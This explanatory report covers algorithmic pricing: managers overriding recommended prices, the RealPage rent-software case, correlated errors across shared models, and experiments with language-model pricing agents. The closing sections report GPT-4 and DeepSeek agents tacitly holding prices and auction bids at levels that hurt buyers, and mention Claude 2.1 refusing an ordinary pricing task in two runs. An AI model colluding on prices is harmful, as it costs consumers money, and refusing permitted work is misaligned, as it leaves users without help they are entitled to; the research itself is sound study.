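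The mandates also protect only the buyer. If a shop's agent sells $90 kettles for $9, each payment is properly authorised, and the customer's mandate gives the bank no reason to refuse it. The shop has to set its own price floor in software that the agent cannot change.

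## How people accept or override recommended prices

A price floor stops software from selling a kettle for $9, but not from charging $90 for one that should cost $75. To catch errors of that size, many firms have a person approve the software's prices or let managers replace them. This protects the firm only if the person's prices are better than the ones they replace. People tend to correct the software when they know something missing from its data. They tend to add errors when they follow habit or apply the same adjustment to many different products. When checking a price takes much more effort than accepting it, they approve nearly everything.

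### Knowledge that is missing from the data

A US retailer of car parts used software to flag slow-selling products for removal from each store. Its merchants, the employees who choose the stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial in which the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others. The trial ran for 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

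The overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall, but for products new to the market they raised it by more than 23%. The software had no sales history for a new part, but the merchants could ask suppliers, who already knew how many units car dealers were ordering for warranty repairs. Most of the range was older parts with long sales records, and overrides on those parts lowered profit.

The merchants were deciding what to stock, so the percentages don't apply to prices. The explanation probably still applies, because a pricing program also depends on past sales and has little information about a new product.

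Salespeople with local knowledge may still set less profitable prices than central pricing that uses the data better. Columbia Business School describes a company that let its sales force adjust list prices locally. Researchers estimated that optimising prices centrally for each market could have raised its profit by up to 27%.

### Habit and the fear of unsold stock

The Spanish fashion chain Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks at the end of each season, and one manager per country decides the markdowns. Before Zara introduced pricing software, managers cut a price when the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale. They also cut prices to merge two price groups into one, which left them fewer decisions. The software recommended the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. In a controlled trial in Belgian and Irish stores in 2008, the software raised clearance revenue by about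 6%, according to Caro and Gallien (2011).

Zara extended the software to other countries but let managers overrule it. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied about 374,000 decisions over seven clearance sales. In the winter 2010 sale, managers of Zara's own stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations and franchise managers followed 46.4%. Managers who deviated usually chose a lower price than the software recommended, often cutting a price it had recommended keeping.

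These overrides fit the old routine. The chance of an override rose by about 0.9 percentage points for every extra week the stock was likely to last. But selling everything can bring in less money. If a shop can sell 80 coats at €50 or 100 coats at €35, it earns €4,000 at the higher price and €3,500 at the lower one. Staff can see the 20 unsold coats at the higher price, but they can't see the €500 lost at the lower one.

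Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides to habit and to the visibility of stock. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, could also cause them if managers regard unsold clothes as a loss. The managers' pay doesn't explain the overrides, because they earned more when revenue rose.

Zara tried to get managers to follow more of its price recommendations by changing what they saw on screen. It first showed them how much revenue they were earning relative to the full-price value of their stock, which made no clear difference. A year later it added each manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers of Zara's own stores. All countries got the new screen at once, so something else may have contributed to the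 increase.

The study measured how often managers followed the software, but not what each override cost. The 2008 trial is the main reason to think the overrides were mostly mistakes.

People can also price badly because they are inconsistent. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modelled each salesperson's past pricing at an aluminium retailer in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*. In a field experiment, salespeople who saw their model's price while quoting earned more profit, even though the model did not include what they had privately learned about the customer.

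### Telling good overrides from bad ones

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, software sets a discount for each product in each country, and category managers can deepen it. The managers may spot a fashion trend before it shows up in the sales data. But they propose the same discount for every country, which ignores local differences, much as Zillow's alleged overlays ignored differences between houses.

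*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two randomised trials in which Zalando let managers override recommended prices for some products but not others. Three of the four researchers worked for Zalando.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 32,897 in 12 countries | About 650,000 in 8 countries |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
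| Overrides that Zalando blocked | Only from the half with the worst profit forecasts | All |
| Effect on the price of overridden products | +30% | +14% |
| Effect on their revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Effect on their profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% change is measured from a small base, because one half of these products would together have lost money if the overrides had gone ahead.

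In the second trial, Huelden and colleagues found that blocking overrides had no overall effect on profit because good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out. They split the overrides in half using a forecast that compared the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price. Blocking the half with better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the other half seems to have raised it, though that estimate was too imprecise to be sure. A firm could use such a comparison to allow promising overrides and block the rest.

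This filter could fail if demand patterns shift abruptly, because it relies on the demand forecast. If the forecast is wrong, the filter will reject the overrides that would correct the error. The trials were also too short to show whether clothes that stayed unsold at the higher prices needed deeper discounts later.

An override affects later recommendations too. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by Maxime Cohen and others, explains that overrides change the sales data the algorithm learns from. The software gets no sales data for prices that managers reject.

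### Why hotel managers copied the recommendation

*Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) examines almost 6 million daily price records from nine family-run hotels, each with about 50 rooms, over about 14 months. That is roughly 1,500 prices per hotel per day, because each type of room has its own price for every future date. A separate company supplied the price recommendations. Managers could accept a set of recommendations with one click, but to choose their own prices they had to open other screens and type them in.

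The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week, while managers changed the actual price about once every 35 days. Garcia and colleagues found that when managers updated a price that had matched the old recommendation, they copied the new recommendation exactly 84% of the time. If the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, they copied it 95% of the time.

Managers therefore copied recommendations most often when a faulty one would have done the most harm. The researchers' explanation is that busy managers look only at large gaps, and then click "accept" instead of working out a price themselves.

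The company that supplies the recommendations has a reason to exaggerate them. It advertises the revenue its clients gain, so it benefits when managers update their prices promptly. Suppose the best price for a room rises from €100 to €110. The manager might not bother to change the price if the recommendation is €110, but might if it is €112. In the researchers' model, the lost profit grows with the square of the pricing error. Leaving the price at €100 loses 10² = 100 units of profit, while copying €112 loses only 2² = 4, so the exaggeration raises profit if it gets the manager to update the price.

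Garcia and colleagues estimated that the recommended price changes were about 1.2 times as large as necessary. They could not inspect the algorithm, so they inferred this from the managers' behaviour. When managers typed in their own prices, a 1% change in the recommendation moved the price by only about 0.72%. Part of the gap probably comes from managers' distrust of the exaggerated recommendations. The rest arises because managers mostly type in a price when they know something that contradicts the recommendation.

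According to the model, the managers saved only 1% to 3% of the profit they would have lost by never changing their prices. Letting the software set every price would have saved 4% to 36%, depending on the hotel, mostly because it would have changed prices more often. These percentages are shares of the loss from mispricing, which is much smaller than a hotel's total profit. No hotel tested full automation. The estimates also describe ordinary days, so they are of little help in judging how much a manager saves by catching a serious error, such as a recommended price of €12 for a €120 room.

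Some rent-setting software accepts its own recommendations automatically, so no one has to click to approve them. People can also rely on software more when they are able to override it. In a laboratory experiment, between 45% and 86% of participants delegated their pricing to an algorithm, and significantly more did so when they could override it (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*). If people then rarely check the algorithm's prices, the right to override has increased its influence without adding much protection.

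### How many seconds each price gets

Suppose one employee spends six hours a day reviewing price changes and takes 30 seconds to decide whether each price makes sense, enough time to look at the old price, the cost and a rival's price. That employee can review 720 changes a day.

| | 100 changes a day | 100,000 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time available for each change | 3.6 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
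| Share one reviewer can check properly | All, in 50 minutes | 0.7% |
| Reviewers needed to check everything | 1 | 139 |

If one change in 1,000 is wrong, the small shop gets a wrong price about every ten days, and its reviewer has plenty of time to catch it. The large shop gets 100 wrong prices a day. A reviewer who checks 720 changes at random will see, on average, fewer than one of them a day.

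The large shop can have software choose which 720 changes the reviewer sees, such as the biggest ones. This would catch a kettle that falls from $41 to $14, but would miss a policy error that makes every price 5% too high. The reviewer can find such an error by looking at the average price change and profit margin for each product group, which takes no longer for 100,000 prices than for 100.

Zalando's software recommends discounts for about 900,000 articles across 25 countries, according to *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024). Reviewing each article once for 30 seconds would take 7,500 hours. In the process Huelden and colleagues describe, a second group of managers approves the category managers' discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check only whether the overall discount suits the country's targets, which is a sensible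 use of their time but means they don't check individual prices.

People don't always scrutinize recommended prices more when they have more time for each one, or copy them when they have less. At Zara, each additional price group made managers of company-owned stores 2.6 percentage points more likely to override the software, apparently because they went back to merging groups. It made franchise managers 1.5 percentage points less likely to do so, though the evidence for that effect is weaker.

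### Advice that raises prices

Small online sellers often write their own pricing rules on a dashboard, and the company that runs the dashboard can offer warnings, ready-made rules or a chatbot. Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested how such advice affects prices. They recruited 966 people online and paired them as competing sellers. Each seller chose a starting price and a rule for how to price after being the cheaper or the more expensive seller. The rules then set prices for 50 periods, and the cheaper seller made the sale in each. Each pair played five of these games and could revise their rules between games.

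Prices ran from 2 to 10, and sellers had no costs. Full competition would have pushed the price down to 2.

| What both sellers saw | Average market price |
|---|---|
| The dashboard alone | 3.43 |
| A neutral chatbot | 3.52 |
| A warning about price wars | 4.13 |
| The warning and a chatbot that favoured cooperative rules | 4.15 |
| The warning and a menu of three ready-made rules | 4.26 |
| The warning and a one-click rule that starts at 10 and matches the rival | 5.28 |

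The neutral chatbot made no significant difference, although 74% of the people who had it sent it at least one message. The warning alone raised prices by about 20%, and adding a chatbot that repeated the warning raised them no further. The one-click rule raised prices by 54%. Sellers who received the warnings or ready-made rules started at higher prices and chose rules that undercut less.

Sellers could still write any rule, and only 40% of the rules in the one-click group were price-matching rules. Prices rose even though a person made the final choice. A platform that takes a commission on sales has a reason to give such advice, because it earns more when prices are higher.

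The chatbots ran on Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, and a stronger one might have had more influence. When Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models write the rules themselves, Llama set lower prices than people using the dashboard alone. In a smaller test where both sellers were models that reason at length before answering, the average price was 5.20, about the same as in the one-click group. These models mostly chose high starting prices and rules that matched the rival's price.

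The researchers also tested what happens when only one seller gets the advice. They ran the rules people had written for the first game against those of sellers who had used only the dashboard. The one-click group's rules raised the average price by 0.63, compared with 1.85 when both sellers had the same button. So much of the increase seems to have come from competitors receiving the same advice, as they would if they bought their pricing software from the same company.

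## One rent-setting model used by many landlords

Many of the largest U.S. landlords have bought their pricing software from one company, RealPage of Richardson, Texas. Its main programs, YieldStar and its successor, AI Revenue Management, recommended rents for about 3 million apartments. RealPage estimated that it controlled at least 80% of the market for such software.

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords to the case in January 2025. Most of the public detail about the software comes from their amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025). RealPage denies wrongdoing and no court has tested the complaint, so the account below of how the software worked and how landlords used it is the government's.

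### From pooled leases to a daily rent

Landlords gave RealPage data that their rivals could not normally see, including applications, renewals, future vacancies and signed rents after discounts. RealPage also used data from landlords who used only its other products, such as its property management software. It had data on more than 16 million apartments in all, and it used this data to calculate a rent in five steps.

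1. **Training.** Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its newer program on millions of past leases and applications. This produced a set of learned parameters, numbers that turn facts about a building into forecasts of supply and demand. The program applied essentially the same parameters to every client in the country.
2. **Forecasting.** Each night the software predicted how many apartments in a building would become vacant and how many people would apply. It recommended a new rent if leasing was ahead of the forecast or behind it.
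3. **Comparison with rivals.** The software picked nearby buildings with similar apartments and used their signed leases to calculate a minimum and maximum market rent. It never recommended a rent below the minimum, but it could go above the maximum. If the rivals' range rose, it recommended an increase even when the building was filling on schedule.
4. **Size of the change.** It estimated how many leases the building would gain or lose at each rent, again using rivals' data, and looked for the highest rent that would still fill the target number of apartments.
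5. **Individual apartments.** It adjusted the rent for features such as a good view, and charged more for leases that would end when many others did. Rivals' data could affect this step even if the manager had rejected the recommended rent.

Suppose a building charges $1,800 for a one-bedroom apartment, halfway between its rivals' minimum of $1,600 and maximum of $2,000. Both then rise by 5%, to $1,680 and $2,100. To stay halfway, the building must charge $1,890, although there is no reason in its own leasing to raise the rent.

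If the rivals use the same software, this creates a feedback loop, as the Justice Department alleged. Suppose the software raises every client's rent by $10 for some other reason and then adds the average increase among each building's rivals. If rivals that aren't clients keep their rents the same, clients' rents end up $15 higher when a third of the rivals are clients and $100 higher when 90% are. Empty apartments would probably stop the increases sooner.

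### How RealPage made acceptance easy

A property manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time. Each rejection needed a written reason based on information unavailable to the software, such as building work nearby. A RealPage pricing adviser read the reason and, if the adviser disagreed, took the matter to the manager's boss. Accepting a recommendation therefore spared these managers a possible argument as well as the typing that hotel managers avoided by copying recommendations.

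The software could also accept its own recommendations. By default, this feature allowed changes of up to 3% a day and 8% a week, so a rent could rise by 36% in four weeks without anyone approving it. Landlords could change the limits or turn the feature off. RealPage allegedly trained its advisers to persuade reluctant clients to turn it on with a limit of zero, so that the advisers would later only have to persuade them to raise the limit.

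Between January 2017 and June 2023, landlords set 40% to 50% of rents on new leases within 1% of the software's recommendation, and more than 85% within 5%. The 85% figure is weaker evidence of the software's influence than it seems, because rents rarely move 5% in a day. A manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often have been within 5% of the recommendation anyway.

### What the government alleged and what the courts decided

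The Justice Department's main claims were that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share confidential data through RealPage, that they had agreed to use its software in a way that aligned their rents, and that RealPage had used the pooled data to monopolise the market for rent-setting software. The complaint quotes a RealPage executive who said that landlords using the software would "likely move in unison versus against each other". It also describes a RealPage user meeting in May 2021 where representatives of 15 landlords told one another their plans for renewal rents and discounts.

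The legal dispute is about whether this amounts to an agreement. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices but allows them to reach similar prices independently. Bisnow's *RealPage Is Ready To Hit Back In The Fight Over Rent Pricing* reports that landlords' lawyers argued that using the same software is not price-fixing, and pointed to a judge's dismissal of a similar case against Las Vegas hotels. The hotel case is an imperfect precedent because the complaint did not establish that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. RealPage's settlement with the government left the question open because the parties agreed to it without a trial or any ruling on the facts or the law, according to the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025).

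The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing algorithms cost renters in the buildings that used them an average of $70 a month. RealPage disputes that its software harms renters. Its *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022) says that in weak markets the best strategy is often to cut rents and keep apartments occupied. RealPage's lawyer said that the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

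### What the settlement requires

The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms.

| | What the government alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind each recommendation | Included rivals' confidential data | Only the owner's data and public data, with narrow exceptions |
| Data for training | Included recent confidential leases | Confidential data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
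| Limits on rents | Never below the rivals' minimum, but sometimes above their maximum | Rents can go as far below the range as above it, and the landlord decides how far |
| Automatic acceptance | RealPage pushed clients to use it and widen its limits | Each landlord must set the limits individually |
| Rejected recommendations | Written reasons and appeals to the manager's boss | RealPage may not obstruct rejections or reward acceptance |
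| User meetings | Landlords discussed rents and discounts | No discussion of pricing strategies |

One exception covers buildings with less than two years of their own records. If the owner of such a building has no comparable one, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. The settlement bars RealPage's existing models from distinguishing areas smaller than a state, and bars future models trained on confidential data from distinguishing any areas within the country. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The settlement lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

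A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, Newsday reported. North Carolina's own case against RealPage was still active at the time, according to WSOC-TV. The landlord LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million in June (MLex, 2026, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*). In July, the government proposed a settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge (Department of Justice, 2026, *Competitive Impact Statement*).

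Renters brought separate class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment companies. A federal court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The court judged the settlements fair to renters but did not find that anyone had broken the law. The settling companies deny wrongdoing, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

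The federal settlement stops one landlord's current data from being used to set another's rents. It still lets competing landlords use the same model with the same learned parameters, so if the model misjudges demand, they can all make the same mistake. The limit on training data may also make some mistakes last longer, because after a lasting change in the market, the model can't learn from new leases for at least a year. Each building's own recent data can correct only part of the error.

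### Why shared errors don't average out

Suppose *n* landlords each set a rent with some error. Each error has an average of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between any two landlords' errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, one landlord's error does not help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, their errors are identical.

The average error is the sum of the errors divided by *n*, so its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is the variance of the sum divided by *n*². The sum's variance contains *n* terms of *s*², one for each landlord, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *rs*², one for each ordered pair of landlords:

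variance of the average error = [*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] ÷ *n*² = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 100 landlords, the variance is 0.01*s*² if their errors are independent and about 0.60*s*² if the correlation is 0.6. Adding landlords shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below *rs*². The next table shows the typical error in a city's average rent when the right rent is $2,000 and each landlord typically misses it by $100.

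| Correlation between landlords | 100 landlords | 10,000 landlords |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 | $1 |
| 0.3 | $55 | $55 |
| 0.6 | $78 | $77 |
| 1 | $100 | $100 |

When landlords' pricing errors are independent, a tenant who finds one apartment overpriced can rent a cheaper one nearby. The overpriced apartment stays empty, and its landlord learns that the rent is too high. If a shared model sets every rent 5% too high, the tenant finds nearby apartments overpriced too and may pay the higher rent. The landlord then fills the apartment and sees less evidence of a mistake. Some people will leave the city or share with friends, so vacancies will eventually rise, but a rule against setting rents below the lowest rival rent would slow the correction.

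The damage depends on how many landlords use the model. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, according to WSOC-TV. If all of those rents were 5% too high, the average rent would be about 1.7% too high before other landlords responded. If the model priced a third of the apartments in a city with 90,000 one- and two-bedroom units at $2,000 a month, the same error would make tenants overpay by a total of $3 million a month.

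Unlike collusion, which only pushes prices up, a shared error can also make rents too low, which costs landlords money and helps tenants. A landlord could look for shared errors by pricing a small random sample of apartments with another method and comparing how quickly they and the other apartments fill.

### August 2007

Companies can make the same mistake without sharing a vendor. In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered heavy losses. These funds bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short those rated as expensive, so that their gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market would mostly cancel out.

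Khandani and Lo (2007) could not see what the funds owned, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* they simulated a simple strategy of the same type. It bought shares that had just done badly compared with the market and sold short those that had done well. The strategy lost almost 7% in three days, then gained almost 6% on the fourth. Funds that had borrowed several times their own money would have lost several times as much.

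Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund closed its positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash. Its trades lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which moved prices further. The quick recovery fits this account, since a lasting change in the companies' value would not have reversed in a day. Khandani and Lo inferred the trades from returns and simulations, so their account remains a hypothesis.

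The funds had built their own systems, but they used similar data and methods and ended up with similar positions. The formula above treats *r* as fixed, but in August 2007 each fund's reaction to its losses caused further losses at the others. A correlation measured in a calm month can therefore understate how closely companies will move together in a crisis.

### How often language models make the same mistake

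Companies that set prices with language models could face the same problem, because many would rely on a few base models, the general-purpose models that vendors build their products on. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models to find out how much their mistakes differ.

When two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

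These percentages are not correlations, so they can't replace *r* in the formula. A third test by Kim and colleagues, in which twenty models rated how well résumés suited particular jobs, comes closer to measuring *r*. The gaps between each model's ratings and a person's were correlated across models at about 0.65. Part of that correlation may come from the human ratings, since a rating that was too harsh would make every model look too generous.

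Research from 2026 has found similar patterns:

- *Forecasts.* *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This measure counts surprises as shared errors, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1. The models may also have seen some of the outcomes in training.
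- *Copies of one model.* *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model. Ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.
- *Fifteen leading models.* In *When Does Combining Language Models Help* (2026), the average correlation between two models was 0.46 on one group of questions and 0.38 on a harder one. All 15 were wrong together on about 3% of questions, far more often than those averages imply, though this estimate rests on only 22 questions.
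- *Colombian law.* Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The results on Colombian law suggest that using a second model to check the first one's price gives a shop only limited protection. The second model may approve a wrong price because it would have made the same mistake.

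All of these measurements depend on how much agreement we would expect from independent models. Many models will fail a hard question even if they have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement changes with this assumed baseline and with the choice of models and questions. For a city's rents, though, the size of the agreement matters more than the reason for it. If every model misses the same downturn because it was hard to foresee, their errors still won't cancel out.

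### A few base models instead of one vendor

Suppose a very large number of firms divide themselves equally among *k* base models. The errors of two firms have a correlation of *w* if they use the same model and *b* if they use different ones. The variance of the average error is then

*s*²(*w*/*k* + *b*(1 − 1/*k*))

The table below sets *w* to 0.68, the value for the copies of one model, and compares results with *b* at 0.46, the value for the leading models, and at zero.

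| Base models in use | Variance if *b* is 0.46 | Variance if *b* is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68*s*² | 0.68*s*² |
| 4 | 0.52*s*² | 0.17*s*² |
| 10 | 0.48*s*² | 0.07*s*² |

Using four models instead of one would halve the typical market-wide error if the models made independent mistakes. At a correlation of 0.46, it reduces the error by only about 13%. The two correlations come from different tasks, neither of which involved setting prices, so the table only illustrates how much correlation between models limits the benefit of using several.

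Real firms' errors may be less correlated than this. The researchers asked every model the same questions, whereas two shops would give their models different costs, stock levels and sales records. That should make their errors differ, but the models' broader assumptions, such as how long a boom will last, would probably be similar.

Firms also have little reason to choose a model because it differs from the ones other firms use. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers ranked applicants with language models. Employers as a group hired better candidates when they used the latest models, which were more accurate but made more similar mistakes, than when they chose models at random. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model. A shop that picks an unusual but less accurate model suffers from the extra errors itself, while more varied prices mostly benefit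 other people.

Sharing a base model therefore recreates part of the single-vendor problem. Firms can overprice or underprice together, and similar agents can respond to the same news at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) discusses this risk. A model update could also shift many firms' prices on the same day. But a base model does not by itself give one shop access to another's current sales, as RealPage's software allegedly did for landlords. Someone would have to pool the data, such as a company that sells pricing agents to competing shops and lets each agent learn from all of their sales.

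## Language models pricing against each other

Sellers that rely on similar models may all overprice by mistake. They may also overprice because their pricing agents have stopped undercutting one another, even though no agent has misjudged demand, seen a rival's private data or sent a message. Economists call the second case tacit collusion, in which sellers sustain supracompetitive prices (prices above the level that independent competition would produce) without an explicit agreement.

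Researchers study tacit collusion with a standard experiment. Two or more agents selling similar goods set prices at the same time, see the results and repeat this for hundreds of periods. The researchers choose the demand formula, so they can calculate the competitive price and the monopoly price and see where the agents' prices end up between them.

### The competitive price and the monopoly price

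Most of the experiments below use one market. Each unit costs the seller $1. In the two-seller version, a seller that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells

units = 100 × e^(4(2 − *p*)) ÷ [e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *r*)) + 1]

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The goods are similar but not identical, so a seller that undercuts by a cent gains only a few customers.

| Prices | Units sold | Profit per period |
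|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | 47 each | $22.3 each |
| Both charge $1.92 | 37 each | $33.8 each |
| One charges $1.66, the other $1.92 | 62 and 22 | $41.0 and $20.2 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because neither seller can gain by moving away from it while the other stays there. A seller that moved to $1.40 or $1.55 would earn about 50 cents less a period. The monopoly price, $1.92, is what a single owner of both businesses would charge.

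The last row is the reason high prices tend to collapse. A seller that cuts from $1.92 to $1.66 gains about $7 that period. But if the rival responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the seller loses about $11.50 in every later period. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next period. The threat of permanent punishment deters the cut if

δ ≥ (41.0 − 33.8) ÷ (41.0 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the general form of this condition in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. The condition shows that patient sellers can keep prices high, but not that any particular pricing program will.

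### Learning programs and German petrol stations

Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020) tested this market with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The program keeps a table with an estimated long-run value for every price it could charge after every combination of last period's prices. After each period it updates one entry:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value available next period)

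The learning rate is small, so each result changes a program's estimate only slightly. The programs reached prices above the competitive level although nobody had told them to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other punished it by charging less for a while, and then both raised their prices again.

The programs trained slowly, as learning programs usually do. Their training counted as finished only when each program's preferred price in every situation had stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row.

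Economists still dispute what such results mean, because a program that stops trying low prices too early will also keep its price high. The results depend on the market and the learning method. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning methods against one another in a market with identical goods, where all customers buy from the cheaper seller. After 10 million periods, prices were close to cost in 25 of the 28 pairings.

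The main field evidence comes from German petrol stations that used pricing software, not language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied local markets with two stations and found that margins rose after both adopted the software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations estimate demand better, a lone adopter should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that competition weakened.

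### GPT-4 in a market with two sellers

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the learning programs with language models, which need no training in the market. They first tested five models as lone sellers. Only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. (Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs.)

In the main experiment, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 periods. Each agent received its cost, a price ceiling, its own sales and profit, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods. Its only other memory was the plans and insights it had written in the previous period. It had no access to the demand formula and no way to contact its rival.

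Fish and colleagues gave all agents the same main instruction, to maximise long-run profit, and varied only the instructions that followed. In one version, they told agents to explore but warned that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they encouraged riskier experiments and reminded agents that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. They ran each version 21 times.

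Both versions produced prices above the competitive level. The profitability warning led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The undercutting reminder gave the model no new information, since agents with either prompt always answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

A later version of the paper adds a test of GPT-5.2 from February 2026. The table shows averages over the last 50 periods.

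| | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | $1.47 | $22.3 |
| GPT-4, undercutting reminder | $1.69 | $28.6 |
| GPT-4, the same reminder, told to prefer earlier profit | $1.69 | $28.3 |
| GPT-5.2, profitability warning | $1.79 | $27.2 |
| Monopoly benchmark | $1.92 | $33.8 |

In theory, a preference for earlier profit should make price cuts more tempting. But telling the agents to discount the future made no difference to prices, and their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Fish and colleagues speculate that even an instruction to discount the future makes a model write more about it.

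The effect persisted after two years of progress in models, but its strength varies by model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profitability warning, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting reminder, the average price was below the competitive level.

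Wording also affected bids. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value. When reminded that higher bids win more often, the agents bid close to full value and earned 0.6% of it per auction, compared with 11.5%, at the auctioneer's expense, when reminded that lower bids cost less.

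### How much the fear of price wars explains

Across the 42 main runs, GPT-4 wrote plans totaling about 88,000 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profitability warning.

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and erased its insights. The agent's next price was 3.9 cents higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 3.8 cents.

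The plans therefore influence prices, but the 3.9-cent effect is small next to the 22 cents by which even the lower-priced GPT-4 markets exceeded the competitive price. The effect may build up over many periods, and erasing the insights may have contributed to the 3.9 cents, so the test identifies the plans as one cause of the high prices but doesn't measure how much they account for.

The agents also punished price cuts only mildly. With the profitability warning, an agent followed a rival's 10-cent cut with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period. Because each agent's price also depends on its own last price, the response to a permanent 10-cent cut would grow to about 2 cents. If the response stayed proportional for larger cuts, a seller that permanently cut its price from $1.92 to $1.66 would face a rival charging about $1.87 and would earn about $39 a period, up from $33.8.

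Undercutting such an agent would therefore be profitable. When Fish and colleagues paired agents given the two different prompts, the one with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. Prices seem to have stayed high largely because the agents seldom tried lower prices, and so seldom learned how little a rival would punish them.

### When the sellers differ

Identical agents may settle on a high price unusually easily. Keppo and colleagues tested differences between the agents one at a time, using an open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods.

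| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient (δ = 0.95) | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both patient, one a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one told to maximise current profit only | $1.62 | 10% |
| One unable to see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Language model against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Language model against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
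| Both told to maximise current profit only | $1.47 | 0% |

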